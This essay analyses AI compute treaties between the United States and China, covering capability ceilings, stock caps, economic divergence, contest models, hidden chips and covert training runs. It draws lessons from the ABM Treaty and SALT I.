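A state might also overtake its rival economically, without an attack or a sudden jump in AI. In January 2026, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. It said the administration was laying the groundwork for American dominance in AI.

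An example in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) shows how a gap in growth rates compounds. Plan A is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China regulate AI jointly. If AI made the American economy grow by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the first would multiply by 2.5 each year and the second by 2. If they started at the same size, the American economy would be (2.5/2.0)^10, or about 9.3, times as large as the Chinese economy after ten years.

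China's economy would meanwhile have grown about a thousandfold. Even so, according to Astral Codex Ten, the United States "could easily crush its rival" at that point. The American advantage would build up gradually, with the US economy gaining only 25% on the Chinese one each year.

The result depends heavily on the growth rates:

| Leader's annual growth | Rival's annual growth | Gap after 10 years | Gap after 20 years |
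|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 2% | 1.4-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 30% | 10% | 5.3-fold | 28-fold |
| 150% | 100% | 9.3-fold | 87-fold |

The first row assumes that one country gets the 3.8 extra percentage points of annual growth that a RAND growth model attributes to embracing AI agents, while the other gets none. At that rate, a ninefold gap would take about 60 years to open. Most economists don't expect anything like the last row soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they give a 14% chance to exceptionally rapid AI progress, which they think could greatly increase growth.

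#### Why growth rates might stay apart

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains why a larger economy might grow faster than a smaller one with the same technology. Today, a country can't use extra output to produce many more workers in a few months. With AI that can do both mental and physical work, it could invest output in more AI labour, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger.

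Forethought illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time and k sets how strongly size adds to growth. If k is 0.0005, two economies that start at 100 and 50 reach 200 and 67 after ten years, so the gap widens from twofold to threefold. After 18 years, they reach 1,000 and 91, an elevenfold gap. The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 20, so it can only describe a period before resources run short.

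Trade weakens the argument, because if countries trade freely, the size that matters is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, and thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

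Forethought is more troubled by another objection, that laggards can copy the leader. They can buy, take apart or steal technologies that the leader had to discover. AI companies would also want to sell to foreign factories. Forethought imagines American AI systems directing German workers to build robots in existing German plants, which would leave the new technology in Germany. It tentatively concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

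A reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong disputes this, arguing that leaks and spying happen at human speed. If one country's technology advanced at 100 times the normal rate, its rival's spies would not become 100 times faster.

Even a constant delay can produce a growing gap. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* compares this to cyclists on a descent, where a fixed gap in time becomes a longer gap in distance. If one economy follows the same path as another but two years later, the leader is 4% larger when both grow by 2% a year and four times as large when both double every year.

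#### Divergence without a jump in capability

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026) models how these forces combine. It tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in AI quality, breadth of deployment, and hardware. Each gap affects the others. For example, deploying AI widely provides experience that improves it, and better AI is easier to deploy.

Suppose each of these first two gaps would shrink by about 20% a year on its own. Let β be the rate at which a deployment gap adds to the quality gap, and ρ the rate at which a quality gap adds to the deployment gap. When hardware isn't a bottleneck, the gaps grow if β × ρ exceeds 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The follower therefore catches up if both rates are 0.1 but falls further behind if both are 0.3, even though neither gap would widen by itself.

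Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. In about half, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. That share depends on the range of assumptions chosen, so it is not a 50% forecast. The parameter that determines whether AI progress reinforces itself ranged from −0.30 to 0.50, and about five-eighths of the runs had self-reinforcing progress because that share of the range is above zero. Progress was self-reinforcing in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap.

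Those figures imply that about 78% of runs with self-reinforcing progress reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. In this model, a ceiling that stopped AI from accelerating its own improvement would prevent most of the extreme outcomes. Almost all the remaining cases came from leaders that spent their extra income on more hardware, which let them deploy more AI and earn more, and a training cap would not stop that cycle.

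The model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that companies can deploy it reliably. Both assumptions probably lead it to overstate the danger under a low compute ceiling. Sytsma also stresses that such an economic advantage does not mean the leader can coerce the follower.

A nuclear-armed state with a much smaller economy than its rival could still deter an invasion. But year after year, the rival could outspend it on missile defence, submarine detection and cyberattacks, and offer its trading partners better terms. Slow economic growth could eventually fund the military routes to a decisive lead that had seemed too difficult at the start.

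### What the ceiling has to prevent

The second premise holds only if no lead possible under the ceiling is decisive, whether the lead is in capability or in quantity. The test is the worst case the treaty permits, in which one state has AI at the ceiling and uses its whole quota while the other still has the AI it had when the treaty began. If the first state could disarm or cripple the second, the ceiling is too high, even if AI at that level seems harmless when both states have it.

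A ceiling limits the gap by stopping the leader while the other state catches up. It doesn't limit the number of AI systems, so the case for adding a stock cap is strongest if large numbers of them favour attackers in cyberwarfare or can run weapons factories.

The test also has to cover the whole life of the treaty. Suppose a fivefold economic lead would be decisive and the two economies start at the same size. To stay below that lead throughout a ten-year treaty, the leader's economy must gain less than about 17% a year on its rival's. For a 20-year treaty, the limit is about 8%. A ceiling that is low enough for a ten-year treaty could therefore be too high for a 20-year one, even if the AI it allows stays the same.

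This is why Plan A doesn't rely on a capability ceiling alone. Its ceiling rises at the same rate for both countries, which also agree to confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. Sytsma's results suggest that such limits would work better if they began early. Once the leader's income was five times the follower's, the strongest package of restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12% of those with it.

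## How a ceiling changes the weight of a compute ratio

A ceiling that makes a two-to-one lead in compute harmless may still be too high if one state has seven times as much as another. The second premise, that some ceiling is low enough to be safe, leaves open whether the safe level depends on how unequal the quotas are. It does in a small model, though the model is only illustrative because nobody has measured how AI capability affects a state's chance of winning a war.

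### A formula for unequal contests

Economists who study lawsuits, elections and wars often use a contest success function, a formula that converts each side's resources into its chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, sets out the standard version, which he takes from Gordon Tullock:

p = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

Here a and b are the two sides' resources, and p is the first side's chance of winning. The exponent m controls how much a lead in resources raises the chance of winning. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, calls it the decisiveness parameter.

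A side with resources a has odds of (a/b)^m to 1 of beating a rival with resources b. If it has five times its rival's resources, its odds are 5 to 1 when m is 1 and 25 to 1 when m is 2. When m is 0, the odds are even whatever the ratio. As m grows towards infinity, the larger side's chance of winning approaches 1.

Let a and b be the compute stocks of the two states in a compute treaty, and let m be how effectively AI at the ceiling turns compute into victory. If the best permitted AI can only translate and summarise documents, running five times as many copies adds little military strength. If it can plan cyberattacks or manage drone factories, the extra copies could matter a great deal. Lowering the ceiling therefore lowers m without changing the ratio a/b.

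As in Powell's bargaining model, a state gains by attacking if its probability of winning, p, minus the cost of war exceeds the share it already holds. Suppose the stronger side holds half of what the two states dispute, and war would cost it a fifth of the total. It then gains by attacking only if p is above 0.7.

| Compute ratio | p at m = 0.1 | p at m = 0.5 | p at m = 1 | p at m = 2 | Attack pays when m is above |
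|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| 5 to 1 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 7.2 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| 14 to 1 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

The more unequal the quotas, the lower the ceiling has to be. If m is 0.8 at the ceiling, a two-to-one ratio is safe in this model, but a five-to-one ratio is not.

The value of m at which attacking becomes worthwhile is ln(7/3) divided by the logarithm of the ratio, so it changes slowly when the ratio is high. Doubling the ratio from 7.2 to 14.4 lowers this threshold by only about a quarter, which is helpful because estimates of the present ratio differ by about a factor of two. Cutting the ratio from 7.2 to 2 nearly triples the threshold. Negotiators could therefore allow a higher ceiling if quotas were more equal, although nobody yet knows what a given value of m means for a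 real AI system.

### When a small advantage still matters

The compute ratio matters less as the ceiling falls, but it always has some effect. At an m of 0.1, five times the compute still gives the stronger side a 54% chance of winning instead of 50%. That four-point advantage doesn't justify starting a war when the attacker's losses from fighting would equal a fifth of everything at stake. But if those losses would equal only 2%, attacking is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.52, which happens at five to one when m is above about 0.05. A ceiling that prevents invasions might therefore do little to prevent cyberattacks that carry such small losses. The model exaggerates this danger by assuming that the winner takes everything, which such a cyberattack would rarely achieve.

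At the other extreme, if war costs the stronger side more than half of what is at stake, no value of m makes it worthwhile. A war that ended in nuclear retaliation would surely cost more than that. The ceiling therefore also has to keep the cost of war high, by ruling out AI that could find submarines or disable command systems. At a compute ratio of five to one, reducing the cost from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the safe limit on m from 0.53 to 0.25. An advance that made the stronger side likelier to win and also weakened retaliation would raise m while lowering its safe limit.

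*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a related effect in a different model. Two states each choose whether to race for superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that ruins both. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less the two states need to fear catastrophe for a joint pause to be stable.

This gives some support to the idea of making a lead less valuable, although the paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed. But the prize in its model is superintelligence, and a cap wouldn't make that prize smaller for a state that broke the cap to get it. Roussel and colleagues also find that the temptation to race is greatest when the two states are almost level. Equal quotas would be safest in the contest model, where the danger is an attack, but might increase the temptation to break out of the treaty.

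### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats compute as the only source of power, which produces an odd result when the ceiling is very low. Suppose the United States holds 80% of what the two countries dispute and has five times China's compute. At an m of 0.1, China has a 46% chance of winning a war. If its losses from fighting equal 0.2, China expects to end up with 0.26, which is more than the 0.20 it already has, so it attacks. Lowering the ceiling has made war more likely, because compute no longer gives the United States enough power to protect its share.

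The United States would still have its navy, its allies and its nuclear weapons. A simple way to account for these is to multiply the odds by a fixed number. If other forces give the state with more compute an advantage of 1.5 to 1, the safe limit on m at a compute ratio of five to one falls from 0.53 to 0.27. If they give its rival that advantage, the limit rises to 0.78. The right ceiling for a given compute ratio therefore depends on the rest of the military balance, which will change while the treaty is in force.

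A low ceiling would also make that balance more important. In *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers*, Reppy and Kelleher (2017) write that during nuclear disarmament, advanced conventional weapons become more salient markers of relative power as the number of warheads falls. A state that accepts a small compute quota might likewise worry more about missiles, ships and factories.

The model also assumes that each state devotes a fixed share of its compute to the contest. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argues that the poorer side has reason to fight harder, and that the richer side gains relative to it only when the decisiveness of conflict is high enough. Suppose one state has 50 units of compute and puts 20% into military work, while its rival has 10 units and puts in 60%. The military ratio is then 10 to 6, or about 1.7 to 1, and attack isn't worthwhile until m reaches about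 1.66. But the unequal quota still hurts the smaller state, because the compute it uses for protection could have gone to hospitals and industry.

Another simplification is that attack and defence are equally effective. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) drops this assumption in its model of an AI arms race in cybersecurity. It compares how much an extra unit of attacking AI adds to insecurity with how much an extra unit of defensive AI removes. In this model, a defender can start with the advantage and lose it as its own investment grows. A state with a small quota therefore couldn't assume that an early advantage for defenders would last.

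#### Contests that repeat

A model of a single war also describes decades of rivalry poorly. According to Hirshleifer, each success makes the next one easier, so in the long run one side is likely to dominate unless decisiveness is relatively low. His *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) adds that rivalry without a dominant power can last only if the rivals' incomes also stay above the minimum they need to survive.

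The formula can illustrate this, because p can also stand for each side's share of a prize. Suppose two states divide a prize in each round, and their shares become their resources for the next. Each round then raises the ratio between them to the power m, so the weaker state catches up only if m is below 1. A ratio of 5 shrinks to 2.2 and then 1.5 if m is 0.5, but grows to 25 and then 625 if m is 2.

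In this example, a two-to-one ratio with an m of 1.1 is dangerous over time, even though a single attack isn't worthwhile. A stock cap would partly block the process, since the winner couldn't use its gains to acquire more compute than its quota allows. It could still use them to buy weapons, or to persuade its rival to accept worse terms when the treaty came up for renewal.

### What each cap can do

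In the formula, a training cap mainly limits m, and a stock cap limits a and b. A treaty with only a training cap lets the stock ratio grow, and with it the ratio between the numbers of copies the two states can run.

A larger stock also allows more experiments. RAND notes that American companies have spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, and that limited total capacity restricts how many models China can train at once. The state with more compute could therefore test more training methods and might find one that produces a better model from the same capped run. An uncapped stock can thus also produce a lead in quality, which the training cap was supposed to prevent. If each of that state's copies did the work of two of its rival's, a five-to-one lead in chips would be equivalent to ten to one, and the safe limit on m would fall from 0.53 to 0.37.

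#### Older chips

Developers prefer the newest chips for the largest training runs, but Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) argue in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* that large quantities of less advanced chips could power military systems, intelligence analysis and industrial robots. They therefore want Washington to limit the number of chips sold to China as well as their quality.

They show that older chips have military value but not how much, because they don't estimate how many chips any of these uses would take. Even so, that value is a problem for a treaty that caps only training, because a state could still buy as many older chips as it liked.

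A stock cap would have to count computing power rather than the number of chips. RAND estimates that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. By that estimate, if two countries owned the same number of chips, a country with only B200s would have about three times the computing power of one with only 910Cs.

Phillips-Robins and Tan also suggest that the United States aim for a lead of about eight or nine to one, slightly below their estimate of the current ratio. They report that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants to stop chip sales if the lead falls below ten to one. Both proposals are for export policy without a treaty. But their aim is to protect the ratio for its own sake, so Washington might be reluctant to accept more equal quotas in return for a higher ceiling.

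#### Cutting both stocks by the same percentage

If the standard formula is right, equal percentage cuts do nothing to help the weaker side, because p depends only on the ratio. Hirshleifer's 1989 paper offers an alternative in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' resources:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − b)))

The constant k plays the same role as m in the standard version. With k at 0.02, stocks of 50 and 10 give the stronger side a 69% chance of winning. Halving both stocks reduces that chance to 60%, and cutting both by 90% reduces it to 52%. Under this formula, a low enough cap on stocks could make an unequal ratio nearly harmless without any change in the AI itself.

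Hirshleifer thinks the ratio version suits battles on uniform ground with full information, while the difference version suits conflicts with refuges, imperfect information and tired victors. Ewerhart, an economist at the University of Zurich, says accounts of military practice suggest that extra forces bring increasing returns until a side matches its opponent, and diminishing returns after that. The ratio version doesn't produce this pattern.

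A conflict between the United States and China would probably look more like the second description, since both are large countries that keep their most important systems secret. But this is a weak basis for a treaty, and China would have reason to reject a quota that was safe only if the difference version were correct.

#### What inspectors would have to see

A stock cap is harder to verify. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman, who discuss this work, think states could limit the problem in a treaty on superintelligence by locating training clusters away from the compute that runs AI for the military. Inspectors could then visit the training clusters without entering military data centres.

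This works for a training cap, but a stock cap has to include military data centres, because chips there contribute directly to the ratio that the smaller state fears. If the treaty exempts these centres, both governments can move chips into them. If it includes them, inspectors have to enter some of the most sensitive buildings in each country, or the governments need another way to count the chips inside. The contest model therefore supports a stock cap most strongly, although governments would find that cap the hardest to accept.

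### Hidden chips under a low cap

A lower stock cap can be less safe, although one might conclude otherwise from the model. The cap applies only to chips that inspectors know about, so any others matter more as it falls. Suppose one state hides 100,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for chips already smuggled into China.

| Permitted stocks | Actual ratio if the larger state hides the chips | Actual ratio if the smaller state hides them |
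|---|---|---|
| 5 million and 1 million | 5.1 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 500,000 and 100,000 | 6 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 50,000 and 10,000 | 15 to 1 | 1 to 2.2 |

The hidden chips hardly matter in the top row, but in the bottom row they either triple the larger state's lead or put the smaller state ahead.

Current estimates of chip production are too imprecise for very low quotas. Phillips-Robins and Tan report that the Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. That gap is for only one company in one year. Inspectors at chip factories could presumably narrow it for future production, but they would find it harder to trace chips made before the treaty.

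#### The nuclear version

Nuclear strategists faced the same problem. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, considers a country that needs about 100 missiles left after a first strike to retaliate. Each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target. To leave the country with fewer than 100, the attacker has to fire just over 200 missiles if the country starts with 200, more than 800 (two for each target) if it starts with 400, and more than 2,400 if it starts with 800.

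Schelling was writing about surprise attack, but we can also use his numbers to work out how much a cheater would have to hide. If a treaty allows each side 200 missiles, a few extra are enough for a successful strike. At 400 each, the attacker has to hide more than 400, and at 800 each, more than 1,600, so small violations become useless at higher limits.

The Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues* likewise rejects any form of nuclear disarmament that would give countries with hidden weapons "an extraordinary advantage". It warns that nuclear war could become more plausible if the American and Soviet arsenals became very small and probably more vulnerable.

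The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation is less worried. It argues that small numbers of nuclear weapons are not especially good at defeating armies, and that a disarmed world would have a strong enforcement system that answered violations with a swift conventional response. States would then have less to gain from rebuilding their arsenals in a crisis.

The first part of this reply also applies to hidden chips, provided they run only AI at or below the ceiling. With m at 0.1, even a 15-to-1 compute ratio gives the side with more compute only a 57% chance of winning. The greater danger is that a state uses hidden chips to train AI above the ceiling.

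#### A hidden training run

Suppose the training cap is again the amount of compute 100,000 H100s can deliver in 100 days, and a state secretly starts a run ten times that size on 100,000 hidden H100s, which will take 1,000 days. A rival with a legal stock of five million H100s could do the same run in 20 days, so it could discover the violation after 900 days, break the cap itself, and still finish first. A rival with only 50,000 H100s would need 2,000 days, so it would finish 1,000 days after the cheater even if both started on the same day.

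A covert project with 100,000 chips would therefore probably bring little advantage under something like Plan A, in which both countries keep large legal stocks. It might bring a large advantage if governments had dismantled the supply chain for AI chips. Talks on restarting AI development could take years, while the covert project made its training methods ten or a hundred times more efficient. The project might then be only a few years from automating AI research, with no legal competitor.

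Cheating is more tempting the longer a state can hide it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) values continued cooperation at 1 and winning an AI race at some multiple of that. It suggests that the first state to defect might have only about a 50% chance of winning if its rival detected the violation quickly, but a much higher chance if it could build a substantial lead before detection.

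Suppose cooperation is worth 1, winning a race is worth 2, losing is worth 0, and a race has a 20% chance of ending in a catastrophe worth 0 to everyone. If a defecting country has a 50% chance of winning when there is no catastrophe, defection is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.8, which is less than cooperation. With a 90% chance, it is worth 1.44. Defection is worth more than cooperation once the chance of winning exceeds 62.5%, and low legal stocks of compute make that threshold easier to reach because they slow the rival's response.

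#### Chips in other countries

Chips in countries outside the treaty have a similar effect. The United States and China together hold 82% of the world's AI compute. If they cut that tenfold, they would keep 8.2 units between them for every 18 in other countries. Either could then change the ratio between them by renting chips abroad or getting help from an ally.

Reppy and Kelleher write that an agreement reducing the United States and Russia to about 500 nuclear weapons each would probably have to include the smaller nuclear states, most of which have between 100 and 300. They expect such negotiations to be harder than talks between two countries. A very low cap on compute stocks would also need to include more countries.

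Stock caps therefore have a practical minimum, which depends on how many chips inspectors might miss. If they could miss 100,000, the smaller state needs a quota of at least one million to keep hidden chips from adding more than 10% to its stock. At a ratio of five to one, the larger state would then have five million chips, enough to exceed the training cap tenfold in 20 days without hiding any.

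## Unequal limits in earlier arms treaties

Governments have accepted unequal arms limits before. Supporters of unequal compute quotas argue that states tolerate inequality when the permitted level is harmless, and of three earlier treaties, only the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 comes close to showing this. It kept both superpowers' missile defences too weak to protect either from the other. SALT I, which they signed on the same day, rested on a nearly opposite idea, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 left its members with fleets that could win a war.

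### A ceiling on missile defence

By the early 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each have destroyed the other even after a surprise attack. But with effective missile defences, a country that struck first might have hoped to survive by shooting down the few missiles its rival had left. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that each side would have built more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences, and that the two governments limited defences to prevent this arms race.

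The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (Federation of American Scientists) allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each, one around the capital and one around a field of intercontinental ballistic missiles, with up to 100 interceptor missiles per site. It barred both countries from defending their whole territory or building "a base for such a defense". The 1974 *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) cut this to one site each. The United States kept the site at its missile field and the Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, though each had the right to switch once to the other type of site.

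One hundred interceptors could not stop a serious attack. A single American submarine carried 16 Poseidon missiles, usually with ten warheads each, so if every interceptor had destroyed one warhead, 60 would still have got through. The real system was much worse. The State Department's 1972 *National Intelligence Estimate* concluded that Moscow's 64 launchers could probably deal with about 45 targets, including decoys. At best, they could stop an accidental launch or a small attack by a third country.

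The American site in North Dakota had the full 100 interceptors. Lang (2017), in *SMDC History*, dates full operation to 28 September 1975. On the same day, a House committee recommended closing the site, reasoning that a single site could do little to protect American missiles once Soviet missiles carried several warheads each. The Army ended the site's mission on 10 February 1976. Schwartz (1997), in *Missile Defense*, puts the cost at nearly $6 billion.

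From then on, the Soviet Union had a working missile defence and the United States had none. Washington accused Moscow of violating the treaty with a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, but it did not rebuild its own site to match Moscow's. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002), a 1989 American report still concluded that an attacker could overwhelm a defence of only 100 interceptors.

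This is good evidence for the proposal's second premise, that below some level no permitted lead is decisive. It is weaker evidence that a state would sign an unequal treaty, because the limits were the same for both countries. The United States chose to use none of its allowance and could have changed its mind at any time. If China's compute quota were a seventh of the American one, China could not choose to match the United States without exceeding its quota.

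#### The price of a harmless defence

The Moscow system still affected American war plans. Kristensen, a nuclear weapons analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, obtained a declassified history showing that American planners in the late 1960s assigned more than 100 ICBMs, about a tenth of the force, to destroying or overwhelming it. He and two colleagues estimated that the strike would have used about 130 warheads, or two for each of the 64 interceptors. After the Soviet Union expanded the system to 100 interceptors in the late 1980s, the plan probably grew to more than 200 warheads.

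The United States could spare these warheads because it had thousands. If each interceptor stops one warhead, 100 interceptors stop 5% of a 2,000-warhead attack but half of a 200-warhead attack. The same limit on defence therefore becomes more dangerous as the opposing force shrinks.

Russia has made a version of this complaint. In 2007, Kristensen expected the number of Russian ICBMs to fall from about 480 to 150 by 2015. He thought this helped explain why Russian planners worried about the 21 American interceptors in Alaska and the ten more planned for Europe. As in the contest model, the safe limit depended on weapons outside the treaty.

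### Which defences counted as strategic

The ABM Treaty limited defences against strategic missiles, the long-range weapons that the superpowers aimed at each other. It did not limit defences against shorter-range "theater" missiles, but it barred both countries from giving those defences the capability to counter strategic missiles or testing them "in an ABM mode". The treaty did not define strategic missiles or testing "in an ABM mode".

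This mattered little until the technology changed. SALT I's 1972 count included an old Soviet submarine missile with a range of 1,400 kilometres, so governments could reasonably treat any longer-range missile as strategic. By the 1990s, both superpowers had retired their older, shorter-range submarine missiles, and China had a theatre missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres. A defence against the Chinese missile could have fallen under the treaty even if it had little chance of stopping a modern strategic missile.

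Podvig (2000), in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, reports that a 1993 Pentagon review found that testing THAAD, a new American theater missile defence, would break the treaty as officials then understood it. The United States proposed a clearer rule, under which a defence would count as strategic only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres a second. A Chinese missile reportedly reached about that speed, and modern strategic missiles at least 7 kilometres a second.

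Russia wanted a speed limit of 3 kilometres a second for both targets and interceptors. THAAD's interceptor flew at about 2.8, but two designs for the American navy would have reached between 4 and 4.8. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russia also rejected the word "demonstrated" because a system might be able to stop strategic missiles without ever having been tested against them.

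Russia was concerned with what American defences might do in a war, as a state that fears for its deterrent should be. The American rule instead depended on flight tests, which would have made it easier to apply because the other side had some chance of observing them. But it would also have allowed a country to build a powerful defence, as long as it never tested that defence against a fast enough target.

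In January 1995, with the talks stalled, the United States unilaterally declared that THAAD complied with the treaty, and it carried out the first test that April. Podvig notes that Russia could otherwise have filed a formal complaint, but taking part in talks about where to draw the line had put it in an awkward position.

#### The 1997 line

The two sides and three other former Soviet republics signed a compromise in September 1997. The first agreed statement exempted a defence from the treaty if, in tests, its interceptor flew no faster than 3 kilometres a second and its targets flew no faster than 5 kilometres a second and no farther than 3,500 kilometres (FAS 1997). A second statement applied the same target limits to defences with faster interceptors and banned space-based interceptors (FAS 1997).

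But the faster interceptors worried Russia most, and each country would still judge for itself whether its own complied. Instead of setting a speed limit, the two presidents had stated that neither side had plans for interceptors faster than 5.5 kilometres a second on land or in the air, or 4.5 at sea (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1997). The only American system under development in this faster class was naval, and its speed was reportedly just under 4.5 kilometres a second. These limits seem to reflect what the United States already intended to build, rather than the speed at which interceptors would endanger Russia's deterrent.

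The Clinton administration never sent the 1997 agreements to the Senate, and they never took effect. The governments needed nearly four years to agree on a dividing line, even for a weapon with a measurable speed, and they left out the hardest cases.

#### Why the United States left

In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. In the notice, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States blamed terrorists and other states that were developing long-range missiles. Stopping even a few missiles from a small country required a defence of the national territory, and the treaty banned any such defence, however weak. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002 (Bush, 2002, *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*).

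Lavrov (2001), in *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative*, sent the United Nations Vladimir Putin's response to the US decision to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Putin called the decision mistaken but said it did not threaten Russia, because Russia had long been able to overcome missile defences. The treaty therefore ended without either government claiming that the other had become too dangerous. A compute treaty between two states could end the same way if one of them decided that it needed stronger AI to deal with a third party.

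### SALT I and the idea of enough

The second agreement of May 1972 was the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. It froze the number of missile launchers for five years and gave the Soviet Union more. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the figures for silos and submarines:

| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
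|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Total (arithmetic) | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Submarine launch tubes, maximum | 710 | 950 |

Either country could exceed its starting number of submarine launchers only by dismantling an equal number of older launchers. For the United States, this meant giving up 54 older ICBM launchers for 54 submarine launchers (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). These trades left each country's total unchanged, so the United States still had 73% as many launchers as the Soviet Union.

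American officials had several reasons to accept this. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from the month of the signing, points out that the United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers, while the Soviet Union was producing eight or nine missile submarines a year. At 12 to 16 tubes each, these would have added roughly 100 to 140 launchers a year. The notes treat the freeze as a way to stop the gap from growing. Lieshout said Grieco had left out this comparison with what would have happened without a freeze.

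SALT I set unequal limits on missile launchers, but the overall balance was much closer than those limits suggest. The United States had more than twice as many warheads, because many of its missiles carried several, and the agreement did not limit warheads. It also did not limit bombers, of which the United States had far more.

#### Sufficiency

A broader argument, called sufficiency, lay behind these reasons. Once each side can destroy the other after suffering a first strike, extra weapons add little, so the ratio between the two forces no longer matters much.

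Pentagon estimates from the 1960s show how quickly the returns from additional warheads fell. Delivering 400 one-megaton warheads would have destroyed about 76% of Soviet industry and killed about 30% of the population. Doubling the number to 800 would have raised industrial losses only to 77%, though deaths would have risen to 39%. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated much of SALT I, made the same point more bluntly in 1974, asking reporters, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?"

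Richard Nixon had adopted sufficiency as his policy in 1969, but his administration defined it more strictly than Kissinger's question implied. The definition required a reliable ability to retaliate. It also included a comparison with the Soviet Union, which should not be able to do considerably more damage to American cities and industry than the United States could do in return.

#### Jackson and Nitze

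Senator Henry Jackson thought SALT I gave the Soviet Union a permanent lead in exchange for temporary American ones. American missiles carried more warheads in 1972, but Soviet engineers could learn to add warheads to theirs, and the largest Soviet missiles had room for more. Congress approved the agreement with an amendment by Jackson asking the President to seek a future treaty that did not limit the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union.

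Paul Nitze helped negotiate SALT I and later became one of the best-known critics of the talks that followed. In a 1976 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he argued that the balance of forces that mattered was the one after a nuclear exchange had begun. SALT I had frozen the number of heavy Soviet missiles, and the next treaty would allow 308 of them. With ten warheads each, they would carry 3,080, almost three for every American silo. If they destroyed most of the silos, an American president would still have submarines. But using them against Soviet cities could lead the Soviet Union to destroy American cities with the missiles it had held back. Nitze feared that a president in this position might give in, and that Soviet leaders might press harder in a crisis because they expected this.

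His argument shows why being able to destroy a rival is different from being willing to do it. It also depended on Soviet leaders being willing to risk their country on an untried operation while American submarines remained at sea. According to the State Department estimate, the Soviet Union had shown no ability to detect these submarines on patrol in the open ocean and was unlikely to develop one within a decade. Those who believed in sufficiency probably had the better case on the military question.

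Jackson largely won the political argument. In November 1974, Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed on a limit of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers for each side, and SALT II, signed in 1979, kept the totals equal. Jackson and Nitze opposed that treaty too, partly because it left the Soviet Union with all 308 of its heaviest missiles while the United States had none. The Senate never approved SALT II. Equal totals did not settle the dispute because launchers were not what the critics feared most.

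### Floors and ceilings

SALT I, often an attractive precedent for people who think compute ratios could stop mattering, rested on both states having at least the minimum number of weapons they needed. The compute proposal instead depends on keeping both states below the level at which either could do decisive harm. Increasing both sides' holdings would therefore make the ratio between them matter less for weapons but more for compute.

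Suppose two rival states each need 400 deliverable warheads to deter the other. If one has 4,000 and the other has 2,000, both have plenty, and the two-to-one ratio matters little. If both cut their forces by 90%, the ratio is the same, but the first state has exactly enough and the second has half of what it needs. When deterrence requires a minimum number of weapons, lower limits make inequality more dangerous, whereas in the contest model of the previous section, a lower ceiling makes a given ratio less dangerous, at least until hidden chips become important.

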